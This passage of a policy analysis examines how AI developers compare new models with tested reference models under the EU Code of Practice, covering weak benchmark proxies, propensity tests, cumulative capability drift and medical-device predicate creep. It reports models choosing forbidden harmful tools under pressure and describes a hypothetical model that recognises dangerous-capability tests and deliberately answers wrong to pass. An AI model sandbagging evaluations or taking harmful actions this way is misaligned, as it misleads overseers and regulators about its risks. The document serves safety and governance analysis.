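A developer could build a similar test for hacking, using its earlier models' results on simulated networks. It could run that test after every update and run the long evaluation only on models whose predicted score had risen. This would be much better than picking a general benchmark without knowing whether it is relevant.

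The regression still wouldn't be precise enough to show that two models are equal. If the errors for two models are independent, the predicted difference between them is off by up to 5 or 6 points on average, although errors for closely related models may partly cancel out. A success rate of 85% across the 91 pairs among 14 models means getting about 14 pairs wrong, probably mostly ones that were already close. The regression also assumes that the new model resembles earlier ones. If a model is trained in a new way, its performance on easy questions might not predict its performance on long tasks, and this is the sort of model a company should worry about. None of the four expensive benchmarks measured a dangerous ability.

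When Epoch AI launched its general index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks that a model could complete, as measured by METR. A set of benchmark scores therefore carries information about performance on long tasks. But if the relationship is smooth, a gain of just 1 point corresponds to tasks about 15% longer, so a company that dismisses 1 point as trivial may overlook a real gain in capability.

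The Code guards against weak proxies mainly by requiring external validity, including for the benchmarks used to compare models. A company should be able to explain why a virology quiz is a reasonable indicator of the harm in its scenarios. In open-ended testing, a biologist or security expert may also notice an ability that no benchmark covers.

### Changes in what a model tends to do

Capability benchmarks can't detect whether a model has become more likely to comply with harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues found that GPT-4o and o1 had similar chemistry knowledge but refused dangerous requests at very different rates. Later work suggests that such differences are common.

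In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks in simulated workplaces, with a safe tool and a harmful tool for each task. The safe tool always returned an error. The harmful one worked, but the instructions warned the model not to use it and described the damage it would cause. The researchers then added pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. The 5,874 tasks covered hacking, biological and chemical security, and models spreading copies of themselves.

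Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool 79% of the time. Across the models, general capability barely correlated with harmful choices (about 0.10). OpenAI's o3 chose the harmful tool least often of the four models the paper profiles, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini chose it more often than o3. A company could therefore show that a model like o4-mini was weaker than o3 on every benchmark and still release a model more likely to act harmfully.

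The wording of a propensity test can also greatly change its result. o4-mini chose the harmful tool 15.8% of the time when the tool had an alarming name, and 59.3% of the time when researchers gave the same tool a harmless name but left the warnings in place. A company that ran only the first version could conclude that its model was fairly safe. The percentages don't transfer to real workplaces, which would rarely offer a model a choice between a broken tool and a forbidden one. The difference between two models on the same tasks is more informative, and is what a comparison under Appendix 2.2 needs.

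*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) plotted models' hazardous knowledge of biology against how often they refused harmful requests, and the scatter suggests the two may be unrelated. The most capable models often had lower safety scores. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed combining capability thresholds with separate safety benchmarks, which would address this problem directly.

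Appendix 2.2 has no equivalent, and its last condition counts only known differences in propensities. Measure 3.2 only partly closes the gap. It has companies assess "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" lets them argue about which of these a given risk calls for. It would be hard to argue that loss of control doesn't call for assessing propensities, since the Code's description of that risk includes deception and resistance to being modified. A company comparing two models on that risk should run the same propensity tests on both, with several wordings of each test.

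### Models that recognise a test

Some models can detect that they are being tested and might then behave better than usual or deliberately do worse on questions about dangerous subjects. Suppose the reference model scores 60% on a virology test. The new model is capable of scoring 66%, but it recognises a tenth of the questions as a test of dangerous knowledge and deliberately gets them wrong. It therefore scores 59.4% and passes the comparison. A longer test would reduce the random error in that score but would not correct for the deliberate wrong answers.

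If newer models are better at recognising tests, this error will usually make the new model look safer than it is. Claude Opus 4.1 showed slightly more signs of suspicion than Opus 4, which points in that direction. Sehwag and colleagues found that six kinds of pressure, including awareness of evaluation, each made harmful choices more common. That result is about behaviour, so it doesn't show how much a model would hold back on a test of knowledge.

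The Code's duty to minimise sandbagging also covers the comparison benchmarks, and the chapter lists the ability to recognise an evaluation among the capabilities that can be a source of systemic risk. A company that finds its new model recognises tests much more often than the reference model should therefore treat this as a known difference under the last condition. It should also widen its safety margin, because it has less reason to trust the scores.

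Quick tests are poorly suited to detecting suppressed abilities. A benchmark that reports only a percentage doesn't show why the model failed a question. The company would need to read a sample of the model's reasoning, or check whether the score rises unexpectedly after some extra training. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint statement by researchers, still listed low-resource methods for detecting suppressed abilities as a subject for future research.

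### What thorough evaluations miss

A full assessment can fail for many of the same reasons. Outside evaluators also have to elicit a model's full capabilities, and a model that recognises a company's tests may recognise theirs. *The Singapore Consensus* says that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful ability, and that people often discover unexpected ones after a model is on the market.

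The novice trial was more thorough than anything a company is likely to do before a release, but was too small to answer its main question. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. But so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A company that ran the same trial as part of a full assessment could have missed a substantial increase in risk.

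Real-world data can be just as hard to interpret. After Mythos Preview's release, the number of serious software vulnerabilities newly found at 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, according to Epoch AI. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities if someone had spent that much on looking.

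How much a company loses by skipping outside tests under Appendix 2.2 depends on what those tests would have found. If the new model differs by only a few percentage points, probably neither outside tests nor the company's own would detect the difference reliably. The loss is greater when the model has a new kind of capability, because outside experts may try something that the company's staff didn't think of and no benchmark includes.

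### Which new models suit a light comparison

| New model | How well a light comparison works | What it is most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller sibling | Well, if all scores are clearly lower | Weaker refusals and worse propensities |
| Distilled model | Fairly well, if the reference is the model it imitates | A narrow skill that survives while general scores fall |
| Post-trained update | Badly, unless the tests cover what the training changed | Better work on long tasks, changed behaviour, recognition of tests |
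| Same model with new tools | Very badly with written questions | Everything the tools make possible |

A smaller sibling is the easiest case because the gap in scores is often large. If the small model scores 47% on a virology test and its sibling scores 60%, modest errors in elicitation won't change which model scores higher. When the gap is that wide, dangerous capabilities also tend to fall along with general ability. The company still has to test the small model's refusals and propensities separately, as o4-mini shows.

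A distilled model learns to imitate a larger one, so it is unlikely to surpass that model by much at anything. But a company may distil a model on a particular kind of task, such as programming, and the small model could then keep most of the large one's skill at that task while being much weaker at others. This is not a problem for the comparison if the large model is the reference. If the reference is instead the company's small model from last year, the comparison needs demanding tests of the skills the company meant to transfer.

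Post-trained updates are much harder to assess with light benchmarks, and companies would most like to save time on these releases. The old and new versions get similar overall scores, so general benchmarks are little help in comparing individual skills. The developer has usually trained the update to do better on long tasks, which written questions measure worst, and the same training can change how the model tends to behave. A company could still make a reasonable case that the update is similarly safe or safer if it tested both versions on long, automated tasks for each risk, with tools and several attempts, and ran the same propensity tests on both.

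When a company adds only tools, a written test gives the same score as before because the model itself hasn't changed, so the company has to repeat the risk-specific tasks with the tools switched on, as with Model C's computer use. If a tool lets the model act in the world, repeating those tasks may not be enough, and the company should do the full assessment.

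## Small increases across successive releases

Capability increases that are each too small to matter can add up to a large increase over several releases. If each new model may exceed the one before it by up to d points, n releases can add up to n × d points. If the company instead compares every release with the same fixed model, the total stays within d however many releases there are. Appendix 2.2 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets companies disregard "minor" increases, but gives no figure for d and no limit on the total.

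### Five releases with a two-point limit

Suppose a fully tested model scores 60% on a virology test, and its developer treats gains of up to 2 points as minor. The developer then releases five updates, each scoring as high as that limit allows.

| Update | Score if compared with the previous update | Points above the last fully tested model | Points above it if the company fully tests update 3 | Score if compared with the original |
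|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 2 | 2 | 62% |
| 2 | 64% | 4 | 4 | 62% |
| 3 | 66% | 6 | 0 | 62% |
| 4 | 68% | 8 | 2 | 62% |
| 5 | 70% | 10 | 4 | 62% |

In the chain, every comparison is accurate and every gain is within the limit, yet the fifth update scores 10 points higher than any model that outsiders have tested. A full assessment of update 3 would let the company and its outside evaluators examine the 6 points gained by then, while the company can still add safeguards or cancel the release. Untested gains would then be counted from update 3. If a company fully tests every kth release, the untested gain is at most (k − 1) × d.

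A company can still improve its models under a fixed reference. It could release a model that scores 66%, but only after a full assessment, and that model could then become the new reference.

The risk can rise faster than the scores, as in the earlier example of a ten-step task that one mistake ruins. If five updates raise a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 95%, 1 point at a time, its chance of completing the whole task rises from 35% to 60%, though no single update adds more than about 6 points to that chance.

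The chance that a series of small increases passes depends on the statistical rule. If two successive models answer the same 500 questions and disagree on 24% of them, a newer model whose true score is 2 points higher passes the "no significant increase" rule about 77% of the time. Five such updates in a row would all pass about 27% of the time if the errors are independent. The fifth update would pass about 0.2% of the time if it were compared directly with the original model. Under a non-inferiority test with a 2-point limit, a model that has gained the full 2 points passes only 5% of the time, so a series of 2-point gains would almost certainly fail at some step, although smaller gains could still add up.

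### How quickly a minor gain becomes a large one

METR measures progress by the length of software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months, or about 21% a month.

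Turning this into benchmark points requires an assumption about how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes tasks 80% of the time if they are a fifth as long as those it completes half the time, and its success rate follows the usual S-shaped logistic curve. After m doublings, a new model's success rate on tasks that the old one completed half the time is about:

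1/(1 + e^(−0.6m))

| Time between releases | Growth in task length | Success rate on tasks the old model completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.09 times | 52% |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 54% |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 62% |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 73% |
| 1 year | 10 times | 88% |

At this pace, frontier models use up a 2-point allowance in about two weeks. The AI Security Institute's slower estimate for hacking tasks, a doubling every 4.7 months, implies about 19 days. Calling a flagship model's gains "minor" is therefore doubtful after a month and implausible after three, unless the company can show that the gains don't extend to the risk in question. A compressed copy or a small bug fix can still be a minor change a year later, because the company hasn't tried to make the model more capable.

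The figures are rough, and they describe software tasks rather than biology or manipulation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that equal multiples of task length aren't always equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, though, the relationship was close to the one METR assumes, and current models are well past that range.

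A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks may be a poor guide to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. If dangerous work is as messy as office work, companies may have longer than the table suggests. But attackers can choose tasks that suit the model, and a hacker needs only one method that works.

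Capabilities may also be advancing faster. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic had recently advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If progress doubles in speed, an allowance for capability increases that used to last a month would last about two weeks.

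Researchers know the trend in task length better than they know any one model's position on it, which makes drift hard to notice. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human completion times could make the estimated task length for a given model 2.3 times too high or too low. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and about five for Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), so the test alone could hardly rule out that the two models were equally capable.

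Published results show this kind of drift. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives similar estimates for a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks, based on a language model's predictions of how long people would take to complete them.

| Model | Release | Task length completed half the time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 11.8 hours | 7.2–18.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 14.5 hours | 8.6–24.1 |
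| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 22.3 hours | 14.4–36.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 30.6 hours | 18.3–54.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 37.7 hours | 21.6–62.4 |

Each model's interval overlaps widely with the next one's, so a company could have described any single step as within the margin of error. But the first and last intervals don't overlap, and the estimate more than tripled in eight months. The models come from three different companies, so this wasn't a real chain of comparisons under the Code.

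Small differences on a general index can hide progress too. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of forum comments, discusses the index in METR's assessment of Anthropic, where the trend was 29 points a year. At that rate, a gap of 1.6 or 1.7 points between two versions equals about three weeks of progress. A company that ignored a gap of that size at every monthly release would ignore more than half of the field's progress.

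### Medical devices cleared by comparison

The United States has approved medical devices by comparison for about 50 years. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market this way. After many generations, a device can have little in common with its last thoroughly tested ancestor. Critics call this predicate creep.

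Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, traced the predicate ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009. They found a network of 50 devices in 15 product categories, including a 1981 machine for freezing tissue and a surgical sponge. Much of the change came from combining features of several well-understood devices, and some companies may submit intermediate "step" devices mainly to serve as predicates. They didn't test whether the creep was harmful, but they argued that some creep is necessary because a route that accepted only identical devices would prevent all improvement.

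A metal-on-metal hip implant is a clearer case of harm. Its manufacturer combined three features from different predicates, sold the implant without a clinical trial, and then had to recall it because it shed particles. The FDA has since stopped accepting "split" predicates, where a manufacturer cites one device for the intended use and another for the technology. The Code likewise requires a single reference for each risk.

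The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, reviewed the 510(k) route in its 2011 report *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*. It found that clearance generally doesn't establish that a device is safe or effective, partly because the oldest predicates were on sale before the 1976 device law and nobody had systematically assessed them. It recommended replacing the route, though it didn't conclude that the cleared devices were generally unsafe. The Code's exception for models released before July 2025 similarly allows comparisons to start from models that nobody has systematically assessed.

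Unassessed devices can have many descendants. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, looked for evidence on 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two dated from before 1976, and one of these had 183 descendants. The FDA's database had no summary for six others. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests but contained no clinical data.

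Faults can also pass from one generation to the next. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) studied 156 cleared devices with class I recalls, the most serious kind, and found that 44.1% had used predicates that also had class I recalls, while 48.1% later became predicates for other devices. A companion study, as MedTech Dive reported, found that devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled.

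These are associations, and some types of device are riskier than others. Overall recall figures are even harder to interpret. A 2012 review, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, reports that 80 of the 113 most serious US recalls between 2005 and 2009 involved devices cleared by comparison, known as the 510(k) route. Nearly all US devices take that route, so this doesn't show that it is less safe. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that devices with full approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times the rate of high-risk recalls. The FDA reserves full approval mainly for the most dangerous devices, so this doesn't show that full approval makes devices less safe either.

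Repeated changes to fully approved medical devices are a closer parallel to an AI company's repeated updates to a tested model. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional change per year, on average, was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. Devices that needed frequent changes may have had more problems to begin with, but the result fits the concern that small changes add up.

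Drift can occur without regulators becoming more lenient, because a constant standard still allows a difference of d at every step. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* compared the wording of device descriptions with that of their predicates' descriptions and found no sign that the standard had loosened since 2003.

Medical devices that use AI follow the same pattern. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger reported in 2023 that more than a third of the AI devices the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021 had predicates without AI. Among radiology devices, the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 155 devices that the FDA cleared by comparison in 2024. Of their 141 main predicates, 50 didn't use AI, and 137 had also reached the market by comparison.

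### Drug trials and the EU's device rules

Non-inferiority trials can produce the same drift in drug effectiveness, which statisticians call biocreep. Suppose 60% of patients recover without treatment and 80% recover with an established drug. If each new drug may be up to 10 percentage points worse than the one before, two successive approvals could leave patients with a drug that does nothing. Regulators can prevent this by setting the limit as a share of the previous drug's proven benefit. If each new drug must keep at least half of that benefit, the original 20 points can shrink to 10, then 5, then 2.5, but never reach zero.

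Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated series of such trials in *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials* (2010) and found that biocreep was rare unless the comparator's effect changed from one trial to the next, for example because bacteria had become resistant to an antibiotic. Drug companies are also trying to make better drugs, which works against biocreep. With AI, the drift that matters for safety is an increase in capability, which companies are trying to bring about, so the reassuring result for drugs doesn't carry over.

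The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, set stricter conditions than the US route for skipping a new clinical study of an implant or other high-risk device. The new device had to be so similar to an existing one in technical, biological and clinical respects that there would be no clinically significant difference in safety or performance. If the existing device belonged to another company, the manufacturer needed a contract giving it full and continuing access to that device's technical documentation. The existing device's clinical evaluation also had to meet the new regulation, so a competitor's device with only an older evaluation didn't qualify.

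The Code's visibility condition is similar, but the Code is more lenient about older models. It also has no equivalent of notified bodies, the independent organisations that check the evidence for high-risk devices before they go on sale in the EU.

### How far the analogy holds

When a regulator of medical devices, drugs or AI models accepts a small difference at each step and lets the comparator change, the total difference can grow without any single step looking unreasonable. Faults in the comparator can also spread to every product that relies on it. The evidence from medical devices is good on both points but much weaker on how many people this drift has harmed.

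In some ways, the risk is greater for AI models than for medical devices. The FDA reviews each claim of equivalence before a device goes on sale, while an AI company makes that judgment itself. AI models also change much faster. When more than one AI-based medical device from 2024 used the same predicate, the FDA had typically cleared that predicate 1.4 years earlier. At METR's doubling time, the length of tasks AI models can complete would grow about 25-fold in that period. Nobody can recall all the copies of a model whose weights are public, whereas a hospital can return a faulty device.

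But AI companies can test old versions more easily than device manufacturers can. A company that keeps a working copy of an old model can run it on today's benchmarks and compare it directly with the latest release, however many versions came in between. A device manufacturer would have to find or rebuild an old device and perhaps run a new trial. So AI companies don't need to rely on a chain of comparisons between successive versions just because the original is hard to test.

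### Ways to limit the drift

The simplest remedy is a fixed baseline, where a company compares each release with the last model that completed the full assessment, including outside testing. Under the stricter reading, the Code already requires this for new models, and Anthropic's old scaling policy used a similar baseline. A fixed baseline takes little more than running the same benchmarks on a different model, and it limits the untested increase to d.

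Comparing a new model with an older reference model has two weaknesses. If the reference model's tests are saturated, the company has to run both models on harder tasks. The reference model's score can also rise with better tools, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Suppose it scored 60% when evaluators judged it acceptable, but scores 66% with the tools available a year later. A new model that scores 67% with those later tools is only 1 point above the reference model's current score, but 7 points above the score the evaluators accepted. The company should give both models the same tools to compare them fairly, then separately assess whether the reference model is still acceptable at 66%.

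A cap on the total increase is more flexible. A company could compare each model with its predecessor but would have to do a full assessment once the gains since the last one added up to, say, 3 points. This helps when a benchmark has changed and the company can't compare the first and latest models directly. But the errors also add up, so if each comparison uses a new set of 500 questions and has a standard error of 2.2 points, the total over five releases has a standard error of 2.2 × √5, or 4.9 points. Comparing the first and last models directly would keep it at 2.2, so a fixed baseline is better whenever the company can still run the original model.

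An expiry date would stop a model from serving as a reference after a set period, such as a year. It would be easy to enforce because it doesn't depend on any benchmark, and it would end the indefinite use of models from before July 2025. But it could allow higher scores if companies switched to a newer reference, because newer models are usually more capable. Older references aren't always worse, either, as MedTech Dive reported that US devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled, perhaps because problems with those predicates had had time to emerge. An expiry date would work best if the replacement had to be a model with a recent full assessment. Even then, a lot of drift could occur within a year if nothing else limited it.

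Selecting releases at random for full assessment doesn't depend on the company's measurements. If each release has a probability q of being selected, the probability that none of n successive releases is selected is (1 − q)^n. For five releases, this is 59% with a one-in-ten chance of selection and 33% with a one-in-five chance. The AI Office would have to make the selection, since a company could avoid choosing the releases it was worried about. For models on a company's own servers, the testing could take place after release to avoid delays.

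Lefkovich and Rothenberg make a more targeted proposal. The FDA would map the relationships between devices and ask for more evidence where a device differs sharply from its closest predicate. The AI Office could do the same with the reference models that companies name in their Model Reports, looking for long chains or sudden additions such as computer use. Outsiders probably couldn't do this for the AI Office. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

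Of these remedies, the fixed baseline should come first because it is inexpensive and directly addresses the cause. Random assessments would help too because they can find dangerous abilities that the benchmarks miss. Both still depend on the quality of the full assessment. If it misses a dangerous ability, the model becomes the new baseline and later models can have the same ability without failing the comparison. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes a study in which Mooghali and colleagues examined 193 high-risk medical devices with full US approval. Most of what regulators could observe before approval had no significant association with later recalls, and the researchers stressed the need to monitor devices in use. Companies could reduce the risk from missed abilities by letting outside evaluators keep testing similar models after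 release, even though the Code exempts them from doing so.
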